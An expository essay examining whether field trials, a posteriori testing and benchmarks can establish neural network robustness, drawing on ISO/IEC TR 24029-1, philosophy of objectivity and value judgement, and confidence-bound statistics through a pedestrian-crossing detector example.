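# Can field trials and benchmarks establish that a neural network is robust?

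## The claim and the terms it uses

The robustness of an AI system is its ability to keep its level of performance when circumstances change. Engineers look for evidence of it by measuring error rates on test data, proving theorems about what the system can output, and trying the system out in the places where people will use it. In March 2021 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1), an overview of these methods for one kind of AI system, the neural network. Subclause 4.2 sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. It says that the empirical ones "rely on subjective observations" and that the resulting data is "not necessarily reproducible due to the inclusion of subjective assessment".

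The empirical class consists of field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking. Developers usually compare AI models using benchmarks, and a field trial is often the last check before a system goes into service. If the remark is true and as damaging as it sounds, much of the evidence people offer for the robustness of neural networks is weaker than it looks.

TR stands for "technical report", a type of document that provides information but sets no requirements to comply with. This one gives background on existing methods in 31 pages. The European standards bodies adopted the same text in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

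### Neural networks and robustness

A neural network consists of many simple elements joined by links, each with an adjustable number called its weight. An element multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its link, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function to the sum and sends the result to further elements. In an image system, the first values are pixel brightnesses. The last value is often a score, for example between 0 and 1, for whether some object is present, and the software reports that the object is there if the score is above a cut-off such as 0.5.

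A small change of input can change that score a lot. If the brightness of pixel *i* changes by δᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight on its link, the sum in a first element changes by the total of wᵢδᵢ over all the pixels. With a million pixels and weights that average 0.001 in size, changing each brightness by only 0.01, always in the direction that raises the sum, shifts it by 10. Rain and dirt seldom change all the pixels in the worst direction, and most of their effects cancel out, but an attacker can compute that direction, and later elements may magnify whatever change remains. Changes to the network's settings can also move the score. Engineers often round the weights to fewer digits so that a network will run on cheaper hardware, and a scene that scored 0.51 before the rounding may score 0.49 after it.

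Suppose a city mounts a camera at a pedestrian crossing. A neural network marks the pedestrians in each frame, and the traffic light stays red for cars as long as the network detects anyone on the road. The network must work in rain, at dusk and with a dirty lens. A miss can kill someone, while a false alarm only delays traffic. Suppose also that on dry days at noon, the network finds 98 of every 100 pedestrians.

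Whether this detector is robust depends heavily on the definition. ISO/IEC define robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A note adds that the technical report deals mainly with changes in the input data, though the definition is broad enough to take in hardware failure. Read literally, it rules out every camera ever made, since a bag over the lens is a circumstance. The drafters do not seem to have meant it literally. They say that a tester's goals should settle to what degree the system has to be robust, and they describe robustness properties as showing how well it performs on atypical data, compared with the data of ordinary operation. (A December 2025 draft of Part 3 in the same series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), keeps the phrase "under any circumstances"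 but separates unusual conditions inside the intended domain of use from conditions outside it.)

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) drops the word "any" and defines robustness as the ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. It treats robustness as specific to the condition, so evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. An auditor therefore needs an explicit claim that names the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. For the crossing, such a claim might read: "This version of the detector finds at least 96 of every 100 pedestrians in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour." A test can provide evidence for or against that claim, but a pass would not show how well the detector works with the dirty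 lens.

The criterion for passing also fixes a problem with the ISO/IEC wording, which a system can satisfy while performing poorly. A detector that finds only 60 of every 100 pedestrians, whether in sun, rain or dusk, maintains its level of performance but misses too many people to be acceptable.

It makes sense to ask only whether a test can establish a bounded robustness claim of this kind, because no method could establish the unbounded one.

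### Three classes of method

The drafters first distinguish observing a system from proving something about it. They then divide observation into two kinds, a division they present as their own choice. They say statistical methods give reproducible measures of robustness on specified datasets. Reproducible here means that results agree when other people repeat the test, with other equipment or at another place. Typically, testers measure performance on a reference dataset, measure it again on data that represents the changed circumstances, and deem the system robust if the drop is small enough.

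Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, and Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers them in detail. ISO/IEC recommend them above all for stability, the extent to which the output changes when the input varies. They note that a system can be stable without being robust, or robust without being stable. At the crossing, for example, a network that reports "no pedestrian" for every frame is perfectly stable but misses every pedestrian. ISO/IEC still regard stability as a strong indicator because it makes the output more predictable.

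Empirical methods rely on experimentation, observation and expert judgement. The drafters give each class of methods its own question, and a second question for when conditions change. The table gives both questions in plainer words, along with a version for the crossing.

| Class | Question about the system | Question when conditions change | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Do the measured properties reach the target threshold? | How does the measured performance respond? | How many more pedestrians does the network miss in 10,000 labelled rain frames than in 10,000 dry ones? |
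| Formal | Can one prove the properties over the whole domain of use? | Do the new conditions still lie inside the domain of the proof? | Can a brightness change of up to 2% per pixel ever make the network lose the pedestrian in this frame? |
| Empirical | How far do the properties hold in the scenario under test, and is the behaviour satisfactory? | Do the properties still hold in other scenarios? | Does the crossing work well enough through a wet November? |

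The subjectivity comes from the word "satisfactory", since someone has to judge whether behaviour is satisfactory. Someone also has to choose the threshold in the first row, which is one of the objections to the whole classification. On the statistical side, the drafters acknowledge that no general method exists for assessing whether a dataset is relevant, and that the assessment often relies on human judgement.

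The technical report's list of terms defines only one of the three empirical methods, the field trial. It is a trial of a new system in the actual situations for which its makers intend it, perhaps with a restricted group of users. "Situation" includes both the environment and the process of use, so a field trial of the detector covers the real camera and street as well as the maintenance crew, who sometimes fail to wipe the lens as they should.

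The list has no entry for "a posteriori testing", and the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean testing after training, or after a product has gone on sale. As a working definition, a posteriori testing is testing in which someone judges the outputs after the system has produced them, because nobody fixed a reference answer beforehand. The bibliography of the Russian edition, GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), gives this reading some support. It lists several works on field trials (a robot at a train station, a telephone service for rail travellers), then a paper on automated tests for driverless cars and three works on evaluating machine translation, then several works on benchmarks. Translation suits the definition well because a sentence has many acceptable translations and nobody can list them all in advance, so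 someone has to look at what the machine produced. The fit is imperfect, though, because one of the three works introduced BLEU, a metric that scores a translation by its overlap with reference translations that people wrote beforehand. The document also lists BLEU among the metrics for statistical methods.

At the crossing, a posteriori testing could mean that two technicians review a week of recordings and decide, case by case, whether the light behaved properly. If a man stands at the kerb for a minute looking at his phone and then leaves, they have to decide whether the system should have counted him. The person or program that decides such cases is called the judge, and much of the difficulty with this kind of testing is knowing how far to trust the judge.

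"Benchmark" has no entry either, but its usage is more settled. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. If four companies want to sell a city a pedestrian detector, the city might run all four detectors on the same 5,000 labelled street images and rank them by the share of pedestrians they find.

### From goals to a decision

Before they classify the methods, ISO/IEC describe a typical workflow in six steps, which applies whichever methods the testers pick.

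The first step is to state the robustness goals and choose metrics that will show whether the system meets them. The city's traffic office might decide that the detection rate in rain can be at most two percentage points lower than in dry weather, and stakeholders such as the police or a disability group could then be asked to approve that criterion. The drafters want fairly detailed goals and warn that "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is too vague, because the same network could comply fully or not at all depending on which inputs one picks.

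In the second step, the testers plan by selecting methods (in practice a combination), describing the test environment, arranging the data collection and specifying edge cases, such as a child in a dark raincoat or a wheelchair half hidden by a parked van. This step produces a written testing protocol with the rationale, design and proposed analysis. The drafters refer to the clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, the standard on trials of medical devices, for the protocol's contents.

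In the third step, the testers run the tests in the real world, in simulation or in both. In the fourth, they analyse the outcomes with the metrics from the first step, and in the fifth they interpret the analysis. In the sixth, they decide whether the system has met its objectives. If it has not, they go back to whichever earlier step needs correcting.

That last loop deserves some suspicion, because the repairs that the drafters list include new robustness goals and new or modified metrics. Such changes can be legitimate, since a first metric may turn out to measure the wrong thing. If the detector loses pedestrians for only a single frame at a time, for example, the share of frames with a miss will overstate the danger. But the same freedom allows a tester to keep changing the goals or metrics until the detector passes. The protocol guards against this, as it does in medicine, by committing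 the testers to an analysis before they see the results. A field trial can have such a protocol as easily as a statistical test can.

### What the drafters claim

The two phrases from subclause 4.2 differ in strength. "Rely on subjective observations" describes all empirical approaches, but "not necessarily reproducible" allows for empirical tests whose results other people can reproduce. The reason given for the milder phrase is that the data includes subjective assessment, which applies only as far as a given test includes any.

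The drafters write that testers usually need to use statistical and empirical methods together, because empirical data may not be reproducible. Empirical methods complement the assessment when the other two classes are "not sufficient or viable". The drafters do not write anywhere in the classification that a field trial or a benchmark cannot establish robustness. A reader can easily infer this from the word "subjective", but the inference needs an argument that the drafters do not supply.

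They do not think the other classes can assess robustness alone, either. In current practice, they write, no method assesses robustness as a whole. Each targets one aspect and yields a partial indicator, and assessors have to combine the indicators. They also warn that in any kind of testing, testers can hardly vary the inputs widely enough to obtain "any guarantees on system performance". This applies to the 10,000 labelled rain frames as much as to the wet November. If "establish" meant "guarantee", neither statistical testing nor field trials could establish robustness, and subjectivity would not be the reason.

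The document's terminology is also somewhat inconsistent. It introduces the workflow by saying that there are different ways to assess robustness "using objective information", and it lists empirical methods among them. It defines validation as confirmation through "objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, which is roughly the purpose of a field trial. A few pages later, it calls the observations from such a trial subjective. Probably nobody intended a contradiction. A committee wrote the text, and "subjective" may have been shorthand for "involves expert judgement". But the two terms mean different things, and the case against empirical tests depends a good deal on which one a reader has in mind.

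### Who needs an answer

The question will soon have legal weight in the European Union. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack throughout their lifecycle. Owotogbe and colleagues note that providers that breach their obligations risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

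These duties were to start applying in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices. The crossing detector would probably belong to the stand-alone group, because the Act counts safety components in the management of road traffic as critical infrastructure.

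The Act does not specify what level of robustness is appropriate or how to show it. Under the Act, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Benchmarking is one of the three methods that ISO/IEC classed as relying on subjective observations, so a company preparing its evidence for 2027 may find that the law encourages a kind of test that the best-known overview of the field treats as a supplement. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that the legal instruments set expectations without specifying how to audit robustness. They also distinguish a test, which produces observations under particular conditions, from an audit, in which someone judges whether those observations are adequate for the claim. For the crossing, an auditor would have to judge whether observations from one wet November are enough.

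## The argument that these tests give only subjective evidence

Suppose the two technicians watch the recordings from the wet November and report that the crossing worked satisfactorily, and someone in the traffic office objects that this is subjective. ISO/IEC also call field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarks subjective, but their list of terms doesn't define the word. Calling a test subjective could mean at least four things, some much more damaging to the test than others.

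### Four senses of "subjective"

"Subjective" could mean that a person's judgement enters the result. The technicians had to decide whether the man at the kerb with the phone wanted to cross, and their decision became part of the data. It could also mean that observers disagree, so another pair of technicians would have reported something else. It could mean that the tester chose what to test, for example by putting the camera on a well-lit shopping street instead of the dark road past the school. Or it could mean that the result depends on the tester's values. An engineer who dreads traffic jams more than accidents might pass a borderline case that a parent would count as a failure.

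A result can be subjective in one of these senses but not the others. An engineer might pick 10,000 labelled rain frames on a whim, but everyone who counts the detector's misses on those frames will get the same number. Two technicians can use their judgement on every case in a month of recordings and still agree on all of them.

"Objective" is just as ambiguous. The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses of the word in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013, first published in 2004) and argues that none reduces to another. Someone who calls a claim objective in any of these senses is saying "I endorse this and you should too", but the grounds for that trust differ from sense to sense.

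For Douglas, a result has procedural objectivity if it comes out the same whoever carries out the procedure. In her example, a multiple-choice test, the markers need no judgement once someone has made the answer key, and they all arrive at the same score. A result has concordant objectivity if competent observers agree on it, even though each used their own judgement. A city that cannot write a rule for every case at the kerb can therefore still show that its observers agree about those cases.

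Douglas also separates two kinds of objectivity that people often confuse. Detached objectivity rules out using values in place of evidence, as in "I want the detector to be safe, therefore it is safe", while value-free objectivity rules out any use of values in the reasoning. She would drop value-freedom as an ideal, because it is not irrational to consider some errors more serious than others. A tester who ignores a recorded miss because the contract is worth millions lacks detachment, but one who demands more evidence because a miss can kill someone uses values legitimately.

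Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* that almost everyone accepts the influence of personal and social interests on the choice of a research problem. Philosophers argue about whether values may influence the gathering of evidence and the acceptance of hypotheses. Choosing the conditions for a robustness test is part of gathering evidence, and testing a detector on a well-lit street can make it look more robust than it is. The remedy is to state the street lighting in the claim, so that nobody takes the result as evidence about dark roads.

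### The argument, reconstructed

The following argument is the strongest case a reader could build from the remarks in subclause 4.2 against field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarks. It is a reconstruction, and nobody at ISO or IEC published it.

1. Empirical tests depend on someone judging whether the observed behaviour is satisfactory.
2. Results that depend on judgement are not reproducible.
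3. Results that are not reproducible are only subjective evidence.
4. Subjective evidence cannot establish robustness.

It follows that empirical tests cannot establish robustness. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

The argument works well against some tests. Suppose the project manager who bought the detector stands at the crossing on a few afternoons, keeps no record and writes in an email that the detector performs well in the rain. A colleague goes on other afternoons and thinks it performs badly. A third person would have nothing to look at to settle the matter, and the city would be foolish to rely on either of them. Every premise of the argument holds, or nearly holds, for this test.

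However, the argument needs stronger premises than the drafters offer to reach such a strong conclusion about the whole class. They write that empirical data is "not necessarily" reproducible. If premise 2 said only that results that depend on judgement may not be reproducible, the conclusion would be only that empirical tests may fail to establish robustness. That is true, but it is equally true of a statistical test with too few frames.

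### Whether someone always has to judge

A car's electronics can record whether an airbag inflated. In a field trial of driverless cars, testers can count the crashes in which one did, and two people who read the same logs should report the same count. Similarly, the city could run an infrared beam across the road at the crossing and log each time the cars got a green light while something interrupted the beam. If the testing protocol defines this as a failure in advance, nobody has to judge afterwards whether the behaviour was satisfactory.

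Even here, some judgement remains. Someone decided to count airbag deployments, someone may have to work out whether the software or another driver caused the crash, and a plastic bag can interrupt a beam. Clear outcomes also tend to be rare. A crossing may go for years without a collision, so testers who need an answer sooner have to look at near misses, which are much harder to define. Field trials can therefore involve anything from almost no judgement to a great deal, and the most informative ones often need a fair amount.

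The word "satisfactory" also covers two different decisions. The technicians may have to judge each event, or the traffic office may have to decide how many failures a month it will tolerate. The traffic office can decide this once, before the trial begins, and a statistical test needs the same kind of decision. ISO/IEC define a robustness property in statistical testing by one or more thresholds that the metrics have to meet, and add that different organisations and situations call for different goals.

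Benchmarks fit premise 1 even less well. A benchmark has a fixed set of cases and a fixed scoring rule, so scoring it is much like marking Douglas's multiple-choice test. Premise 1 holds without exception only for a posteriori testing, which has no answer key.

### Whether judgement makes results irreproducible

People who use their own judgement can still agree. Douglas argues that their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between people who followed a rigid procedure, because people without a procedure had more opportunities to disagree. If two technicians work in separate rooms without a rulebook and classify 990 of 1,000 events the same way, it is hard to dismiss the result as one person's opinion.

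Testers therefore need to measure whether judges agree, and ISO/IEC list a suitable measure, Cohen's kappa, which expresses how far two annotators agree. They say that people use it mainly to check the quality of data after "error-prone" human annotation. A tester can also apply it to the technicians at the crossing, to check whether their subjective assessments are reproducible. Kappa appears in the document a few pages after a sentence that could lead a reader to assume that such assessments are not reproducible.

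Premise 2 is close to the truth for some results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Douglas's earlier work, a series of experiments on whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Experts had to classify tissue samples as benign or cancerous, and they disagreed a lot.

Agreement can also mislead. Douglas warns that a group may share an illusion, or values that lead all its members to overlook the same thing. If the detector's manufacturer trained both technicians and taught them that a crouching child is "outside the detection envelope", they will agree that missing one is not a failure. She sees an unresolved tension in choosing observers, who need enough common training to discuss the same thing competently but enough diversity that they do not all have the same blind spot. A city might reasonably pair one of the technicians with someone from the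 disability group.

A tougher critic could object that the technicians' agreement is evidence only if they judge correctly, and that nobody can check this without already knowing the correct judgements. The sociologist Harry Collins raised a similar problem about physics in 1985, using the disputed attempts to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. Physicists must know whether their apparatus is reliable to know whether a result is correct, but they can't know whether it is reliable without knowing whether it gives correct results. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists break this circle by reasoned means, such as calibrating the apparatus and ruling out possible errors. Calibration would be fairly easy at the crossing. The city could hire actors to cross or loiter at the kerb on a schedule that the technicians haven't seen, then check how often the technicians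 classify them correctly. Collins answered that what counts as "reasonable" is itself a social matter, but his problem applies to instruments as much as to people, so it gives no reason to distrust technicians in particular.

Results can also fail to replicate when no judge is involved. Teams in psychology, biology and medicine have repeated published experiments as closely as they could, and in many cases did not find the original effect. Much of that research used standard statistical tests with fixed cut-offs. Reiss and Sprenger attribute some of these failures to researchers who dropped outliers, analysed only a subgroup or reported selectively to get favourable results, and to journals that seldom print negative findings.

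The drafters explain why empirical data may not be reproducible, but they do not mention a simpler obstacle, which is that nobody can recreate the conditions of last November's trial. If the city runs the trial again next year, the rain will be different, the trees will have grown and a new café may have brought more people to the street. The results could differ substantially even if no human judgement were involved. The recordings still exist, though, and new technicians can judge them as often as anyone likes, so the part of this trial that depends on judgement is easier to repeat than the part that depends on the weather.

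### What counts as objective evidence

According to Premise 3, only reproducibility can make evidence objective. The standards that the drafters work with do not support this. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the standard vocabulary of quality management, was in force in 2021 and defined objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something" (quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Objective evidence*). ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026. According to the notes to the 2015 definition, objective evidence can come from observation, measurement, test or other means, and in an audit it generally consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable.

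Observation comes first in that list of means, and neither the definition nor the notes require the observation to be repeatable. Auditors do need something they can verify, which the project manager's email doesn't give them. The technicians' report does, if the technicians kept the recordings and noted their decision on each event.

ISO/IEC themselves define validation as requiring objective evidence, and a field trial is about the most direct way to get such evidence. If all evidence from field trials were inherently subjective, the most direct evidence for validation would not count.

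A sceptic may fairly answer that a definition determines only how auditors use a word. A committee could define hearsay as objective evidence, but that would not make hearsay any more reliable. So the objection to premise 3 needs support from something other than a vocabulary standard.

An observation can be good evidence even if nobody can repeat it. A single recording of cars getting a green light while a woman in a wheelchair is still on the road is excellent evidence that the crossing can fail. Reiss and Sprenger cite Arthur Eddington's observation of the 1919 solar eclipse as one of the episodes that persuaded scientists of different backgrounds, though astronomers can now observe only other eclipses.

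Douglas describes another ground for trust, which she calls convergent objectivity, where someone reaches the same result by different routes. A birdwatcher who recognises both the colouring and the song can be more confident than one who has only the colouring. One person can gather this kind of evidence without a second observer or a second trial. At the crossing, the video, the infrared beam and the police log of complaints might all point to trouble at dusk. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the sources are independent. If fog blinds the camera and also scatters the beam, their agreement on a foggy night is weak evidence.

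### How much certainty "establish" demands

If "establish" means "guarantee", premise 4 is true but useless for comparing methods, because no kind of testing gives guarantees. If it means "support a bounded claim well enough to act on", we need to know whether the subjective element could change the verdict, and we can often calculate that.

Suppose the claim is that the detector finds at least 96 of every 100 pedestrians in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and the recordings show 2,000 pedestrians in such rain. The technicians agree that the detector found 1,950 and missed 30, but they disagree about the remaining 20. The detection rate is 97.5% if the city counts all 20 as misses and 98.5% if it counts none as misses. Both figures exceed 96%, so the disagreement doesn't affect whether the detector passes on this sample.

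If the technicians instead disagree about 100 pedestrians and agree that the detector found 1,870 and missed 30, the detection rate could be anything from 93.5% to 98.5%, depending on whose judgments are counted. Subjectivity now prevents the trial from supporting the claim, and the city needs clearer rules, better cameras or more judges. This range doesn't account for cases in which the technicians agree but are wrong, or for the chance that these 2,000 people were unusually easy to detect. Staged crossings can reveal the shared errors, and a confidence bound accounts for luck in the sample. Within those limits, the amount of disagreement and the distance between the possible rates and the threshold matter much more than whether a human judged the results.

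Douglas also insists that each of her senses of objectivity comes in degrees, whereas premise 4 requires a sharp line between subjective and objective evidence.

### An unstable boundary

The argument also depends on treating empirical tests as a separate class whose weaknesses do not apply to statistical tests. ISO/IEC classify benchmarking as an empirical method, but a benchmark score also fits their description of statistical methods, because it is a reproducible measure on a specified dataset. If the city ranks four detectors on its 5,000 street images, another laboratory with the same images, detectors and script should get the same ranking.

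People have to judge whether the 5,000 images resemble the streets where the detector will work, which could be a reason to classify the test as subjective. But the drafters concede that the data for statistical methods requires the same judgement. They mention techniques that can support this judgement with indicators, for example by analysing a network's intermediate representations (the values it computes between input and output), but these don't replace it. Some benchmarks also use human raters to score the outputs, so they depend on judgement in each case. These benchmarks are a posteriori tests with a fixed list of inputs, and their use of raters is no reason to classify benchmarks that have an answer key as subjective.

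A statistical test involves choices beyond relevance. The drafters list four things a tester has to choose: the test data, the setting of the model (such as how many digits its weights keep), the metric, and the method for deciding whether the system is robust enough. Changing the metric alone can turn a good result into a terrible one.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a dataset use wheelchairs and the detector misses all of them, while it finds 99% of the 9,900 people on foot. It finds 9,801 people in all, a detection rate of 98%. ISO/IEC warn that measures over a whole dataset are sometimes misleading when the classes differ greatly in size. They suggest the macro average as a possible strategy, in which the tester computes the measure for each class separately and takes the mean. Here that is the mean of 99% and 0%, or 49.5%. Anyone can reproduce both figures, but that does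 not help the city decide which one describes a robust detector.

Douglas argues that rigid quantitative procedures remove individual judgement from each case, but that values remain in the choice of inputs and of the thresholds that separate one outcome from another. A fixed rule may also force people to disregard evidence they would otherwise think relevant. Her caution applies to formal methods too, since someone has to write the property to be proved.

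It would be more useful to sort tests by when people make their judgements. In a benchmark with an answer key, they make nearly all of them before the system runs, when they select the images, label them and pick the metric. In the technicians' review, they make many of them afterwards. Someone judging afterwards may be swayed by knowing which result the employer hopes for. Earlier judgements are safer in that respect, but a mistake in the labels or the metric affects every case, and the people who later run the script may never notice it.

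### The argument from induction

The argument about subjectivity is often made alongside a different argument, and the two are easy to confuse. The other argument concerns claims that something holds "under any circumstances". Such a claim covers every possible case, but testers can examine only finitely many, so no amount of testing can prove it.

A test set can contain only a tiny fraction of the pictures a network might encounter. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256^10,000 different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless noise, but the street scenes among them still vastly outnumber any test set. Philosophers call inference from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. The usual example, which Reiss and Sprenger also use, is the step from "all ravens observed so far have been black"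 to "all ravens are black".

The inductive gap doesn't depend on who judges the tests. If the city replaced its technicians with a referee who never made a mistake, the untested cases would remain untested. Subjectivity can also occur without the inductive gap. If a simple lift controller always responds in the same way to the same signals, and only 64 combinations of signals are possible, a tester can try them all. That leaves nothing to infer about other inputs, but someone may still have to judge whether each response was acceptable.

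The inductive gap is therefore no reason to rank statistical tests above empirical ones, though it is a good reason to give up the unbounded claim. Testers can never prove that claim, but they can refute it with a single failure, provided they check that the network was at fault. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed prediction may be due to some other assumption in the experiment, and that physicists need "good sense" to decide what the result means. When the crossing misses a pedestrian, a loose cable may be the cause rather than the network.

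The prospects are better for bounded claims. Reiss and Sprenger note that an agreed rule of inductive reasoning could support the inference from observed ravens to all ravens. Statistical theory supplies such a rule for the detector if the tester draws frames at random from the conditions in which the city will use the detector. The rule does not cover conditions outside the sample, such as snow when all the frames show rain.

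Reiss and Sprenger discuss the randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance so that their own preferences cannot influence who gets which. They write that even when such a trial succeeds, applying its result to a new setting always takes subjective judgement about how similar that setting is to the trial. A city that wants to apply a result from one crossing to its other 200 must likewise judge how similar they are, whether its evidence is a field trial or a statistical test.

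### How much evidence is enough

Values can also enter testing when the observers are careful and the streets are well chosen. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that making value judgements is part of the scientific method itself. He was dissatisfied with the usual arguments for this conclusion, such as the argument that scientists make value judgements when they choose their problems, because his opponents could answer that these choices come before the science starts.

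Rudner argues that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be. People require great confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. The same holds when a statistician picks a significance level. With the common level of 5%, a statistician accepts a one-in-twenty risk of rejecting a hypothesis that is true, and Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is nothing sacred about the levels in common use.

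If he is right, every test that ends in a verdict is subjective in the sense that it depends on someone's values. This includes comparing 10,000 rain frames with 10,000 dry ones, because somebody has to decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable. So the sense of "subjective" that is hardest to eliminate doesn't distinguish empirical methods from statistical ones.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys, and the evidence could be good enough for the monkeys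 but too weak for the children. The laboratory cannot serve both by accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that the batch is safe, but if it reports a probability, each can decide separately.

A little algebra shows how the work divides. Jeffrey uses a standard criterion for rational choice: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each action, and take the action with the higher total. Let *p* be the probability that the detector meets its claim, *G* the good that comes from installing a detector that does, and *L* the harm from installing one that does not. If the city counts doing nothing as zero, it should install the detector when

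*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Jeffrey's example is a frozen lake. Someone who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break has *p* = 0.8. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the threshold is 0.5, and the skater should try the ice. If a soaking is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, and the skater should stay on the shore. A camera that counts visitors in a park might have a threshold near 0.5, whereas one at a crossing where the harm is 999 times the good would need 0.999. Rudner is right that the threshold depends on values, but Jeffrey is also right that *p* is on its own side of the inequality, so testers can report it without knowing *L* or *G*.

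Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he counted the objection among the most serious against his view. He also conceded that his account presupposes a satisfactory theory of probability and does not resemble science as people know it, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. He admitted that the difficulties "may be fatal".

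Rudner's rejoinder seems correct but less damaging than it looks. A tester must decide whether a calculation is good enough to report, and may check it more carefully if the detector will be used at a crossing than in a park. But this is a much smaller decision than whether to let the detector control traffic, and anyone with the data can redo the calculation.

Douglas found a more troublesome problem with Jeffrey's division of labour, which is that values can influence the data before anyone calculates a probability. In the dioxin experiments, how to classify a doubtful tissue sample depended partly on whether one worried more about missing a cancer or raising a false alarm. The technicians face the same choice over the man at the kerb, and a single figure for *p* would not show how they made it. The best remedy is to report the doubtful cases as well. "Between 93.5% and 98.5%, depending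 on 100 disputed pedestrians" gives the traffic office a range to interpret according to its own values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gregor Betz argues more generally that scientists can largely avoid value judgements if they express their uncertainty carefully enough.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Katie Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument but still defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Her reasons are pragmatic and concern how advisers have to communicate their results. A traffic office may have no use for a probability distribution over detection rates and ask only whether it can switch the system on. Whoever turns the distribution into a yes or a no chooses a threshold for the office.

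The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that people who join a profession commit themselves to its standards of inference, so the profession has already decided how much evidence is enough. Those standards still reflect values, but no single tester can adjust them to suit a particular result. Robustness testing has few settled standards of this kind. The nearest equivalent in the ISO/IEC workflow is the first step, in which stakeholders can approve the decision criteria before testing starts. If the traffic office sets both the 96% and the confidence it requires before the first rain falls, an engineer who dreads traffic jams cannot relax them in December. The engineer can still be lenient when judging the man at the kerb, which is a good reason to have someone else judge that case too.

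## What statistical sampling can establish

Random sampling can show how far a test result may be from the truth. Having someone else judge the man at the kerb can't do this, though it does remove one engineer's leniency. If the city draws its test cases at random from the conditions in which the detector will work, and decides beforehand what counts as a failure, it can calculate how high the real failure rate could plausibly be. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same counts gets the same answer, whether they work for the city or the manufacturer. This is the main counterargument to the claim that empirical tests give only subjective evidence, because a field trial can use random sampling just as a laboratory can.

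### Random samples and confidence bounds

The operational profile of a system is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions it will meet in use. At the crossing, the profile includes how often it rains, how many people cross after dark and how many of them push prams. In the simplest kind of random sample, every pedestrian is equally likely to be selected. The city could record the crossing for a year and have a computer pick 3,000 pedestrians from the recording at random.

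The selection of frames must not depend on the detector. If the software stores only the frames in which it detected a person, the sample will contain no misses. The infrared beam across the road would be a better trigger because it works without the camera.

ISO/IEC's description of statistical methods does not require random sampling. A pedestrian detector's miss rate on 10,000 frames filmed in the rain on one street over one weekend would fit the description, but nobody could calculate from it how many pedestrians the detector misses on other days. A field trial at randomly chosen hours of the year does allow that calculation, even though ISO/IEC classify it as empirical.

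Take the 2,000 pedestrians in the rain from the November recordings, and suppose that they were a random sample. If the city counts all 20 doubtful cases as misses, the detector missed 50 people, or 2.5%. Another 2,000 people would have given a slightly different figure, so the city needs to know which true rates could easily have produced a result this good. The statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard exact answer in 1934. If each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at most *k* failures in *n* tests is

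P(at most *k* failures) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* tests fail. Now raise *p* until this chance drops to a small figure α, usually 5%. The value of *p* at that point is the upper confidence bound. For 50 misses in 2,000 it is about 3.15%, so the city can claim with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 96.8% of pedestrians in such rain. The claim was 96%, and it survives both the doubtful cases and the luck of the draw.

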